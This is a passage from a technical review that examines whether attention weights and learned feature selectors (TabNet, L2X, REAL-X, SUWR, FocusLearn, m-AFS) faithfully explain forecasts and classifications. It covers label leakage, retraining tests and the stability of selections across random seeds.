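Even a faithful attention weight would describe only part of a CVTA forecast, because the target's last reading bypasses the attention. In one example, the model forecast a lactate level of 21.33, of which 16.96 was the last reading. According to the published equations, the weights depend on the target and on when each variable was last measured, but not on the readings. Two patients with the same measurement times therefore get the same weights, even if one has a dangerous lactate level and the other a normal one.

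The results therefore justify concluding only that this model's output responds strongly to the variables with the largest weights, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Joshi and Hauskrecht draw. To test the ranking itself, they could remove random sets of variables with the same total weight as the top three, or replace a variable's contribution with its average instead of rescaling the others.

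### Attention against other methods in forecasting

*NVExplain*, the 2026 comparison that tests explanations by replacing top-ranked lags with their average, addresses one of these omissions by including other methods. It uses MOMENT, a forecasting network pretrained on many series, and covers rankings of the latest 128 lags for forecasts up to 72 steps ahead.

Each cell below shows the share of forecast horizons that passed, with a gap in brackets. The gap is the average change in the forecast when the top-ranked lags are replaced, minus the average change when the bottom-ranked lags are replaced, and should be positive. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and TimeSHAP is a version of SHAP for sequences.

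| Method | ETTh1 (industrial) | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 21.8% (−0.087) | 13.3% (−0.090) | 15.6% (0.015) | 54.2% (−0.005) |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% (0.193) | 83.8% (0.134) | 76.1% (0.168) | 48.5% (0.048) |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1% (0.343) | 67.6% (0.222) | 44.4% (0.028) | 64.8% (0.060) |

On three of the four data sets, attention was far behind integrated gradients and had a negative gap, meaning that replacing the lags it ranked lowest moved the forecast more than replacing those it ranked highest. On Weather, attention passed more often than integrated gradients did, but its gap was about zero. In CVTA, replacing the highest-ranked lags moved the forecast more, which is a good reason not to assume that a result about attention in one architecture holds in another.

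MOMENT is a Transformer, and its layers also mix information between positions, so the problem is not limited to recurrent models. Chrysostomou and Aletras likewise found that raw attention did worst on BERT, a Transformer for text, where they had to remove 59% of the words before the predicted class changed.

The test itself has a weakness, because a ranking that contains no information about the model can evidently do very well on it. The method that *NVExplain* proposes measures how much the model's internal state changes from one time window to the next, and it passed at 67.1 to 99.1% of horizons. But by the published formula, each lag's score is a running sum of terms that cannot be negative, so the scores never fall from one lag to the next, and the ranking follows the lags' order in time, whatever the model or the data. Such a ranking perhaps does well because the forecast depends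 mostly on one continuous stretch of readings. Ranking lags by how recent they are would have been a more demanding baseline than a random order.

### From words to variables

The results on text apply most directly to attention over time steps, such as the second stage of DA-RNN, which, like the text models, weights the hidden states of an LSTM.

Input attention weights, as in AFS, m-AFS and the first stage of DA-RNN, are easier to link to individual variables because each weight multiplies its own variable before any mixing. But shuffling them would be a less informative test. If carbon monoxide's weight fell from 0.4 to 0.05 and rain's rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the next layer would receive readings on scales that did not occur in training. The forecast would probably get worse even if the original weights had been a poor guide to importance. The CVTA result has the same problem. Shuffling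 hidden-state weights disrupts the model less, since it only changes the proportions in an average of vectors like those in training.

The text experiments are a further reason for caution about how FocusLearn ranks variables, because its published equations also take the scores from mixed hidden states. The tests cannot be run on the deployed model, which no longer contains attention. Someone could change the weights behind the extra forecast that FocusLearn makes during training, but the result would describe a forecast that nobody uses. The same is true of m-AFS once a random forest makes the predictions. TabNet still computes its masks for every prediction, so a user could shuffle or erase them.

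The guide test of Wiegreffe and Pinter comes closest to the way these methods use attention. They passed attention weights from a recurrent network to a simpler model, much as m-AFS passes its top-ranked inputs to a forest, and the simpler model performed better. This is encouraging for using attention to find useful variables, but it is only an analogy because their simpler model received new weights for each text, whereas global selection uses the same variables for every case.

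Jain and Wallace saw more promise in hard attention, which passes on only a few inputs. They write that the selected inputs are "by construction responsible for model output". That is true of the values that reach the predictor, but the selector may have read all the other inputs to choose them.

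## When the choice of inputs gives away the answer

A per-example selector usually processes every input before choosing which ones to pass to the predictor, so its choice depends on all of them. A predictor trained alongside it can learn to predict the answer partly from which inputs were selected. Leakage is the information about the answer that reaches the predictor through this choice rather than through the values of the selected inputs.

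### A selection that works as a code

Suppose a selector and a predictor together forecast whether tomorrow's PM2.5 will exceed a limit, and the selector may pass only one of the twelve Beijing variables to the predictor. The selector receives all twelve and computes the answer from carbon monoxide and wind speed. It then passes on pressure if the answer is yes and dew point if it is no.

| Day | Selector's answer | Passed to the predictor | Forecast |
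| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Pressure, 1,012 hPa | Yes |
| 2 | No | Dew point, −8 °C | No |
| 3 | Yes | Pressure, 1,031 hPa | Yes |
| 4 | No | Dew point, 14 °C | No |

The predictor only has to detect which variable it received. Any other pressure reading on day 1 would give the same forecast. The system may be very accurate, yet its explanation for day 1 is "pressure", and carbon monoxide and wind speed never appear in any explanation. A deletion test would not expose the problem, because blanking out the pressure on its way to the predictor would ruin the forecast, so pressure would seem to matter.

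Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that joint training can reward such codes. They examined L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a selector and a predictor together. In simplified form, both maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid \mathbf{x}_S) - \lambda\,|S|\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of selected inputs, $\mathbf{x}_S$ holds their values, $q$ is the predictor's probability for the correct answer $y$, and $\lambda$ is the price of each selected input. (L2X fixes the number of inputs instead of charging for them.) Nothing in this objective requires the values to matter.

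Their first result comes from counting. With $D$ inputs, there are $D + 1$ ways to select at most one. If the inputs fully determine the answer and there are no more than $D$ possible answers, each answer can have its own selection, so the best solution never selects more than one input. Each image in the MNIST data set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels and only ten possible answers, and L2X reached 96.0% accuracy there by passing on a single pixel per image.

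The argument also applies to uncertain answers, because a selection can stand for a probability. There are 79 ways to select at most two of twelve variables, enough to encode the chance of pollution in steps of less than two percentage points.

Joint training can also hide a variable that determines which other variables matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which scan to pass to the predictor. The type of scan then indicates whether troponin was abnormal, so selecting troponin as well would add a penalty of $\lambda$ without improving the prediction. The best solution therefore leaves troponin out of every explanation, even though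 it matters for every patient.

These results describe the best possible solutions, which a trained network may not reach.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, to predict the answer from random subsets of the inputs. For every training case, a coin flip decides whether each input stays. Because this choice carries no information about the case, EVAL-X can learn only from the inputs' values. A user then runs it on the inputs that the selector chose. In the pollution example, EVAL-X would have learned to predict tomorrow's air quality from pressure alone, so its accuracy would drop to roughly what pressure alone allows.

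Learning to predict from every possible subset of inputs is difficult, so they checked EVAL-X on three synthetic data sets with eleven inputs by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X gave AUCs up to 0.027 lower than these networks, but both ranked the same method first on all three.

REAL-X, their remedy, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns from random subsets of the inputs, and its selector then learns to pick the smallest subset from which that predictor does well. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, it cannot learn to infer the answer from which inputs were selected. For a fair comparison, they also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains both parts together.

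One of their tests uses the rule called Syn4 in the TabNet experiments, where $X_{11}$ determines which other inputs matter.

| Method | $X_{11}$ selected | Relevant inputs found | AUC, own predictor | AUC, EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAL-X | 100.0% | 98.4% | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 0.803 | 0.740 |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 84.7% | 0.799 | 0.762 |

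REAL-X is the only method that reliably selects $X_{11}$, although 10.7% of its selections are irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. INVASE has the highest AUC with its own predictor but the lowest with EVAL-X. L2X's AUC drops by only 0.010 between its own predictor and EVAL-X, even though it misses $X_{11}$ in three quarters of cases, so a small drop does not guarantee a correct selection.

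On MNIST the drops were much larger:

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, but the comparison puts L2X at a disadvantage. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that used the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a full model's, and this rule tends to select the setting that leaks most. BASE-X is the better control because it differs from REAL-X mainly in the joint training.

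They also used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and that of BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%, again near chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

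The ranking alone is evidence only of plausibility, because a network might use signs that radiologists do not know. But EVAL-X could not diagnose the condition from the other methods' selections either. Together, the two results make leakage the most likely explanation for those methods' accuracy.

### A wider definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define the problem more broadly and find that REAL-X still has it. In their small example, the answer is the sum of two independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

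| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Passed to the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $x_1 = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 0$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

On its own, $x_2 = 1$ leaves the sum at 1 or 2 with equal probability. But this selector passes on $x_2 = 1$ only when the sum is 1. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this label leakage: knowing that the selector made the choice changes the probability of the answer. The choice also reveals that $x_1 = 0$, which they call feature leakage. If $R$ stands for the inputs left out, a selector has neither kind only if

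$$p(y \mid \mathbf{x}_S) = p(y \mid \mathbf{x}_S, S \text{ chosen}) \quad\text{and}\quad p(\mathbf{x}_R \mid \mathbf{x}_S) = p(\mathbf{x}_R \mid \mathbf{x}_S, S \text{ chosen}).$$

They prove that both conditions hold exactly when the probability of choosing $S$ depends only on the values inside $S$, so changing an input outside $S$ does not change that probability.

REAL-X breaks this rule because its selector reads every input. Its predictor could not use the code in the table, since a network trained on random subsets would estimate 1.5 when given $x_2 = 1$. But the selector can still choose evidence that points towards the right answer. Suppose the answer is the majority among three independent coin flips. If a predictor receives one random flip, its best guess is the result of that flip, which will be right 75% of the time. A selector that has read all three can always pass on a flip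 that agrees with the majority. The same predictor is then right every time from a single input, without having learned any code.

EVAL-X cannot detect this kind of selection, because its predictions would also be right every time. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports the problem on text. It deliberately encodes a model's predictions in explanations by choosing words strongly associated with the predicted label. With 10 to 100 words, these explanations score above the cutoff meant to expose encoding. Leakage can therefore be present even when the EVAL-X score is good, though a poor score is still good evidence of it.

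### Selecting one input at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), a method in which the selector never reads an input before selecting it. The selector starts with no inputs. At each step, a network reads the values selected so far and either stops or adds more inputs, and it can never remove one. An input that is never selected has no influence on any decision, so the selection cannot reveal its value.

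In the coin example, SUWR could read the first flip and then the second. If they agree, the majority is settled. If not, SUWR has to read the third. Perfect accuracy then takes 2.5 flips on average, rather than the single flip REAL-X could use. The selector always makes its first choice blindly, because it has not yet seen any values. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that any leak-free method limited to one input must also choose blindly when every combination of input values can occur.

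To test existing methods, they used ten binary inputs and the target

$$y = \left(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 + x_9x_{10}\right)^2.$$

With only 1,024 possible cases, the highest accuracy a leak-free method can reach with a given number of selected inputs can be computed almost exactly. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted $y$ perfectly with two selected inputs, although the values of two inputs cannot determine the sum of five products. There are 45 ways to choose two inputs from ten, more than enough for the choice alone to encode which of the target's six possible values is correct.

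This experiment trained and tested the methods on the same complete set of cases. A second one used separate test data, with these results on Syn4:

| Method | $X_{11}$ selected | Relevant inputs found | Share of selections that were irrelevant | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56.0% | 91.0% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
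| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |

TabNet almost always selected $X_{11}$, so it did not show the clearest symptom of leakage here. The first experiment shows that TabNet can leak heavily, but not that it does so on every data set. REAL-X did noticeably worse here than in Jethani and colleagues' test of the same rule, where its AUC was 0.782, which suggests that these figures depend a good deal on tuning.

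Oosterhuis and colleagues think leakage gives a network more ways to overfit, which would explain why SUWR predicts best on new data. They also say SUWR's explanations are guaranteed to be faithful. The guarantee covers only which inputs the predictor could have used, so a selected input may still have little effect on the answer. SUWR may also select an input only because it helps determine which one to read next.

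### Filling in the removed inputs

Another approach changes what the predictor receives in place of a removed input. A fixed value such as zero makes it easy for the predictor to detect which inputs were selected. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) instead fill the gaps with random values drawn from a model of the data. They placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of clothing, in random order, and trained networks to name the digit. The values of the clothing pixels don't help identify the digit, so selecting those pixels is a sign of leakage, though a poorly trained selector could also choose them by accident. When about 10% of pixels were selected, fewer came from the clothing with random filling than with zeros, with or without REAL-X's separate training.

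Senetaire and colleagues also found that REAL-X is sensitive to the constant used to mark removed inputs. When they varied it from −10 to 9 on synthetic data, both accuracy and selection became much worse outside the range from −1 to 1. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value that never occurs in the data, but they used zero in their experiments.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep joint training and mix every input with noise:

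$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j.$$

The selector sets each $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from the values that input $j$ takes in the data. In the paper's example, ice cream sales occur only above 25 °C. If hidden inputs were always replaced with zeros, a selector could blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor would learn that a blank means sales. Random draws prevent this because they leave no blank for the predictor to recognise.

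Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, which conflicts with the 2024 results. The disagreement is largely about what counts as leakage. Ellinson and colleagues ask whether the predictor can exploit the pattern of removed inputs, while Oosterhuis and colleagues also count selections that depend on the values of removed inputs.

Random filling does not meet the wider definition. In the coin example, suppose the selector keeps the first flip if it matches the majority and the second if it doesn't, then replaces the other two with new flips. All eight combinations remain equally likely, so the predictor's inputs have the same distribution as real cases. But a predictor that repeats the first flip is right 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% for one flip chosen without looking at the results. Ellinson and colleagues report no leakage in their experiments, even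 with highly correlated inputs, so training may rarely produce such solutions.

### How a masked-out input can steer TabNet

Arık and Pfister write that a feature with a mask value of zero "should have no contribution to the decision" for that case. This is true of the feature's own value at that step, but the feature can still affect the decision by influencing the masks.

The TabNet code in PyTorch Frame, a Python library for tabular data (*Source code for torch_frame.nn.models.tabnet*), computes the first mask from the whole unmasked row, as *tab network* does. But it replaces sparsemax with softmax, so its masks contain no exact zeros.

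Suppose carbon monoxide and wind speed both have normalised readings of 1. The first mask gives them weights of 0.65 and 0.35 on a dry day, and 0.35 and 0.65 on a wet day. The predictor receives each reading multiplied by its weight, so here its inputs for the two variables equal the weights. Rain has a weight of zero on both days, but it has still changed the predictor's input and possibly its forecast.

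Soft weights can pass more information to the model than a plain list of selected inputs. If a binary column is 1 half the time, normalising turns its values into −1 and 1. After TabNet multiplies the normalised value by its mask weight, the sign still shows the column's value, but the size is the mask weight, which TabNet computed from the whole row.

A user can measure the effect of steering on a trained model. In a case where rain has a zero in every mask, the user changes the rain reading and runs the network twice, once with the original masks and once with masks recomputed from the new reading. The forecast cannot change in the first run, so any change in the second comes from steering.

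Replacing the input to the first attentive transformer with a constant would prevent this leak. The first mask would be identical for every case, and each later mask would depend only on columns that earlier masks had let through, much as in SUWR. The list of columns with a nonzero weight at any step would meet Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition, but TabNet would have to make its first selection without using any of the case's values.

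### Why a fixed subset cannot carry the answer

If the deployed FocusLearn model uses one subset for every case, as Su's description implies, this kind of leakage is impossible. The predictor would receive carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and the other eight selected inputs on both clean and polluted days, so the selection would carry no information about the day. It would also meet the 2024 condition, because the probability of the selection would be 1 whatever the readings were. m-AFS also avoids this leakage once a forest makes its predictions from a fixed list.

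The protection disappears if the system chooses inputs separately for each case, because the choice itself can then give away the answer. FocusLearn kept ten of 14 electrodes to predict whether a person's eyes were open, and there are 1,001 ways to choose ten electrodes from 14. Two of those selections would be enough to give the answer, with one used for open eyes and the other for closed.

An additive model could decode such a selection. If the small network for one electrode always outputs 5, the total rises by 5 whenever that electrode is in the subset. The electrode's curve would be flat, so a user would conclude that it had no effect.

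The risk of leaking the answer would be considerable, because FocusLearn makes its second training forecast directly from the attention weights, which trains them to carry the answer. Applying new weights to each case could also leak it, even if the list of inputs stayed fixed. A subset of inputs chosen once per batch would reveal less about any single case, but neighbouring moments in a recording often share an answer, so a batch of consecutive readings could still leak that answer.

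Using a fixed subset can also reduce accuracy. In the experiment with ten binary inputs, the best leak-free methods that chose inputs separately for each case were far more accurate than the best fixed subsets of the same average size.

### What a fixed subset does not prevent

Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish their definition from ordinary data leakage, in which a model is trained on information that won't be available when it is used. Using a fixed subset of inputs does not prevent such leakage.

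The most common mistake is to choose the variables using the test data. Suppose a modeller has 288 useless yes-or-no inputs and 20 test days, half polluted and half clean, and keeps the input that best matches the answers on those days. If the inputs behave like independent coin flips, there is an 82% chance that at least one matches on 16 days or more. The modeller would then report an accuracy of at least 80% for an input that does no better than guessing on new days. Using the same subset for every case doesn't prevent this, because the test answers still determined which subset was chosen. The modeller can avoid the problem by choosing the variables, their number and the cutoff using only the training period.

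If a modeller randomly assigns the hours of a time series to training and test data, almost every test hour has a near copy in the training data from an hour before or after. Testing on a later period prevents this overlap if the gap after the training data is at least as long as the input window and forecast horizon combined. A selected column can also contain the answer, such as a daily average that includes hours after the forecast is made. A good selector would rank that column first, and the forecasts would look excellent in testing, but the average would not be available when making a forecast in real time.

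## Tests by retraining and repeated training

If a predictor always receives the same ten variables, the choice of variables carries no information about the correct output for a particular example, but it may still be poor or arbitrary. To test whether it is poor, a researcher trains a model on only the selected variables and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on all of them. To test whether it is arbitrary, the researcher repeats the whole selection from different random starting values and checks whether it selects the same variables.

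Both experiments train new models, so they give only indirect evidence about the model in use. Deleting carbon monoxide from a trained network tests whether that network depends on it, whereas retraining without it tests whether the other variables can replace it. A new network may do just as well with nitrogen dioxide. Raieli and colleagues removed features from sTabNet in an order set by attention weights averaged over ten models, and retrained after each removal. The fall in accuracy is therefore evidence that the top-ranked features carried information the others lacked, but the averaging hides how much the ten rankings differed.

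### Sufficient subsets are rarely unique

If a model with ten variables predicts as well as one with all 16, the ten are sufficient, but other sets may be too. There are 8,008 ways to choose ten variables from 16, and when the variables contain overlapping information, many of these sets could give nearly the same accuracy.

In one task from *Spatio-temporal Multivariate Time Series Forecast with Chosen Variables* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model forecasts air quality at 350 places in China from sensors at only 35 of them. With the same forecasting network, choosing the best-connected places gave a mean absolute error of 16.97, choosing places by value gave 16.71, and choosing the best-connected place in each cell of a grid gave 16.89. These rules are unlikely to pick the same 35 places, yet their errors differ by less than 2%. The choice still matters somewhat, since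 a fourth rule gave an error of 19.37. The paper's own method, which learns an importance score for each place and removes the lowest-scoring ones in rounds, had an error of 15.89. However, it also uses a different forecasting network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the selection.

### FocusLearn on four data sets

Su and colleagues compared FocusLearn, using ten selected variables, to four other models and averaged five runs of each. NAM is the basic neural additive model, which doesn't select variables, and SPAM is an additive model that allows interactions between variables. For the two forecasting tasks, the table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total of the true values, so lower is better. For the other two tasks, it gives accuracy.

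| Data set | FocusLearn | NAM | SPAM | LSTM | XGBoost | Always guessing the larger class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing air (error) | 16.4% | 42.1% | 27.8% | 17.7% | 17.1% | – |
| Hearing aids (error) | 8.1% | 66.6% | 12.5% | 6.7% | 68.5% | – |
| EEG, eyes open or closed (accuracy) | 82.0% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 69.6% | 55% |
| Weather, rain tomorrow (accuracy) | 85.2% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 84.7% | 79% |

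The Beijing result is the best evidence that the selected variables are sufficient. An additive model with ten of the 16 inputs did at least as well as an LSTM and a tree ensemble. But one of the ten inputs is the year, and the curve for the year is fitted only to years in the training data, so anyone using the model later would have to guess how the curve continues.

XGBoost's result on the hearing aid data is not comparable with the other models' results. Su and colleagues also report each model's error relative to a simple benchmark forecast's error (the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE). Both measures are based on the same average error, so the ratio between them should be the same for every model tested on the same data. The ratio is 18 to 19 for four of the models but 1.6 for XGBoost, probably because Su and colleagues filled gaps in the data by interpolation for FocusLearn and the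 LSTM but not for XGBoost, and interpolated values are easy to forecast. FocusLearn's MASE was 1.48 and the LSTM's was 1.27. By the standard definition, a value above 1 means that the model did worse than the benchmark, so the results on this data set are weak evidence of which variables are worth selecting.

On the Weather dataset, always predicting "no rain" would be right 79% of the time, which leaves the models a narrow range for improvement. FocusLearn's accuracy is less than half a percentage point higher than XGBoost's. Su and colleagues report only that the variance of FocusLearn's accuracy across runs was below 0.01, which allows a standard deviation of up to ten percentage points. XGBoost had the higher F1 score, 0.551 against 0.516. The accuracies, F1 scores and class ratio imply that FocusLearn correctly predicted about 38% of the rainy days and XGBoost about 45%.

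FocusLearn leads by a large margin on EEG, but three of the four models compared with it did no better than chance. The LSTM's scores match those of a network that predicts the same class for every reading. On an evenly split test set, always predicting 1 gives an F1 score of 0.667, and always predicting 0 gives zero. Two runs that always predict 1 and three that always predict 0 would average 0.267, the reported figure. The LSTM's learning rate was 0.733, about 350 times FocusLearn's, so its training probably failed.

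Similarly, NAM probably does poorly because FocusLearn's procedure trains the curves better. NAM's far larger error on the Beijing data can't come from a limit on what additive models can represent, because FocusLearn's finished model is itself additive. A NAM with all the variables could closely imitate it by giving the unselected ones flat curves. Overfitting to the extra variables is also an unlikely cause with over 400,000 rows. Better training is a real advantage, but it is not evidence that the variables FocusLearn removed were useless or harmful.

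### Ten variables against all 21

Su and colleagues tested the selection by training FocusLearn on Weather with $n = 21$, which keeps every variable. They report that accuracy with ten variables was more than double the accuracy with all 21, and present this as evidence that the selection is effective.

Since accuracy with ten variables was 85.2%, accuracy with all 21 must have been below 43%. Rainy days make up about 21% of the data, so always forecasting a dry day would give 79% accuracy. Even if the network missed every rainy day, it must also have wrongly forecast rain on more than a third of all days. NAM, which also uses all the variables, reached 81.7% on the same task.

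Harmful variables could hardly reduce accuracy this much. With 21 small networks, FocusLearn can still represent the ten-variable model by making the other eleven curves flat. If it overfitted to the extra variables, its accuracy might fall by a few points, but not far below that of a constant guess.

Failed training is a more likely cause. Su and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned for ten variables. These included a dropout rate of 0.84 in the small networks, so training randomly switched off 84% of the units at each step. Such extreme settings may work for one version of a network but fail for another.

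A fairer experiment would tune both versions separately. It would also include models trained on ten randomly chosen variables and on the eleven that FocusLearn rejected. If the random variables worked as well as the selected ones, the benefit would come from having fewer variables, not from the attention weights.

Su and colleagues also tested variants of FocusLearn on the Beijing data. The test loss was 0.0070 when the first layer used scaling by attention weights and 0.0216 when it was an ordinary linear layer. This suggests that the scaling helps training, although the two layers also differ in other ways. Replacing the LSTM with a GRU raised the loss only slightly, to 0.0072. Su and colleagues report only the losses, not whether the LSTM and GRU versions selected the same ten variables. If they did, that would be good evidence that the selection does not depend on the type of recurrent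 network.

### Selected variables with flat curves

The shape functions give a second way to check the selection, because a selected variable with a flat curve adds nothing to the forecast.

| Data set | Selected | Selected variables with little or no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing air | 10 of 16 | Ozone, rain, hour of the day |
| Hearing aids | 10 of 16 | Sound pressure level |
| EEG | 10 of 14 | Seven electrodes with almost no effect, two with minimal effect |
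| Weather | 10 of 21 | Cloud cover at 9 a.m. |

These are Su and colleagues' readings of the plots. A statistic such as the standard deviation of each variable's contribution over the test data would be more precise.

On the EEG data, the attention weights select ten of the 14 electrodes, but the forecast depends almost entirely on one of them, T7, so it would be misleading to say that the model relies on all ten. The good accuracy is also weak evidence for the selection, because a random choice of ten electrodes would include T7 71% of the time. If the plots are right, a model retrained on T7 alone should reach roughly 82% accuracy.

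That would be a surprisingly strong result for a single electrode, given that XGBoost reached only 69.6% with all 14. A tree ensemble can reproduce a curve for T7 with a series of splits, so XGBoost should have been able to match FocusLearn. XGBoost's settings may explain the gap. Su and colleagues print its learning rate as 2.8467e5, presumably meaning about 0.00003. At that rate, each tree barely changes the prediction, so all fifty trees learn nearly the same thing and together do little more than a single tree would.

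A more serious possibility is that the public code selects variables anew for each batch, which could let information reach the forecast through the selection. A user can rule this out by saving the ten curves, adding them up by hand for the test data and checking that the accuracy is still 82%.

The direction of T7's effect is also uncertain. The curve shows that high T7 values push the model towards label 1, but Su and colleagues define that label inconsistently. They give it as closed eyes when describing the data, but as open eyes when explaining the curve, where they write that high T7 values make open eyes more likely. Checking the labels in the original data would settle which is correct.

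The other data sets have more informative curves. For Beijing, predicted PM2.5 is highest when the dew point is around 0 °C and in January, and lowest with an easterly wind. For Weather, the chance of rain rises sharply once humidity at 9 a.m. passes 60%. It also rises with the day's rainfall up to 17 mm, then drops. Su and colleagues suggest asking meteorologists about that drop. Retraining the model would be an easier first step, because a drop that appears in only one run of five is probably due to chance in training.

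### m-AFS against random forests

Cao and colleagues tested m-AFS on six real data sets by passing the top 5, 10 or 15% of the variable-lag pairs to a random forest. They did the same with the pairs chosen by five other methods, including random forest importance scores. The table shows the results for the top 10%. The first three rows give the mean absolute error in hundredths, and the others give accuracy.

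| Data set | m-AFS | Random forest scores | Best of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRU (error) | 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| DC (error) | 3.18 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| AEP (error) | 3.22 | 3.61 | 3.23 |
| EEG (accuracy) | 95.16% | 85.36% | 85.63% |
| OD (accuracy) | 99.26% | 99.20% | 98.65% |
| WFRN (accuracy) | 95.96% | 98.07% | 96.04% |

Across the six data sets and three sizes, m-AFS beats the random forest scores nine times and loses to them nine times. Cao and colleagues concede that using a random forest as the final predictor favours the features the forest selected, so a draw is a respectable result for m-AFS. But it does not support their claim that m-AFS had the highest accuracy on all the data sets.

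The results also don't show that the selected pairs are sufficient, because Cao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a forest trained on all the pairs. On OD, which has five variables and 20 time steps, five of the six methods each chose ten pairs that gave between 98.5 and 99.3% accuracy. These accuracies are too close to show which list is right.

The industrial data set SRU is a clearer case. For three of its variables, the m-AFS weights peaked at lags of about 5 to 7, 14, and 8 to 10 steps, close to the 6, 14 and 10 that a domain expert had worked out. The random forest's scores showed hardly any of this pattern, yet the features it selected gave lower error than those from m-AFS at all three subset sizes. If the expert is right, the features that gave better predictions were less informative about how the plant works.

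Cao and colleagues' EEG data probably come from the same recording that Su and colleagues used, since both have the same 14 electrodes and almost the same number of readings. Cao and colleagues' forest reached 90.0% accuracy with 14 variable-lag pairs and 96.3% with 42, compared with 82.0% for FocusLearn. But the recording lasts only 119 seconds, with about 125 readings per second, so neighbouring readings are nearly identical. If either team assigned readings to the training and test sets at random, near copies in both sets would have inflated its accuracy. Neither team reports how it divided the recording, so the gap between the forest and FocusLearn may have little to do with the selected inputs.

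### Whether the same variables return

Su and colleagues trained FocusLearn five times on each data set, which is enough for a first check of whether it selects the same variables each time. They published the average accuracy and one set of curves per data set, but not the variables each run selected. It is therefore unknown whether carbon monoxide was selected in all five Beijing runs or in only two. Cao and colleagues report no repeated runs of m-AFS.

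Results from related networks suggest that FocusLearn's attention scores would change somewhat with retraining. *When Attention Fails* trained 1,000 versions of one attention-based LSTM on clinical time series, each from different random starting values, to predict mortality and how severely ill patients were. For the same patient, the attention scores differed significantly between versions and did not consistently favour the same combinations of variable and time. This is the closest existing test to FocusLearn's situation, but it concerns scores for individual patients. A top-ten list depends on averages over many patients, which could be steadier.

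The finding agrees with earlier work on text. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reported that attention differed between random seeds in both LSTMs and convolutional networks, especially on the diabetes records, where Wiegreffe and Pinter also found unstable weights.

Running an explanation method several times on one trained model does not show how much the importance scores would change if the model were retrained with a different seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared these two sources of variation in networks that predict students' results. The scores differed greatly between five networks trained with different seeds, but much less between five runs of the explanation method on one network.

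With very little data, a network's starting values can almost entirely determine which variables are selected. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) selected variables by the size of a network's gradients, using measurements from 13 coral samples. It measured stability with an index on which 0 means no more agreement than random selection and 1 means identical lists. Across 20 seeds, the index was between 0.00 and 0.06. Selection by t-test necessarily scored 1.00, because a t-test on fixed data involves no randomness.

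The best figures for TabNet come from Wa, Lu and Wang (2023), *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*. They propose a variant called InterpreTabNet and a stability score called InterpreStability. To compute the score, they train several models, sum each model's masks into one importance value per feature, and correlate these values between every pair of models. A correlation from 0.9 to 1 counts as 1 point, 0.7 to 0.9 as 0.8, 0.5 to 0.7 as 0.6, 0.3 to 0.5 as 0.4, and 0 to 0.3 as 0.2. The score is the average of these points.

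On data about credit card defaults, they obtained these scores:

| Training cases | TabNet | InterpreTabNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,333 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Even with 10,000 cases, the importance values from any two TabNets never correlated above 0.9, and for about a quarter of the pairs the correlation was below 0.5. A user who trained TabNet twice on such data could easily get different answers about which features matter.

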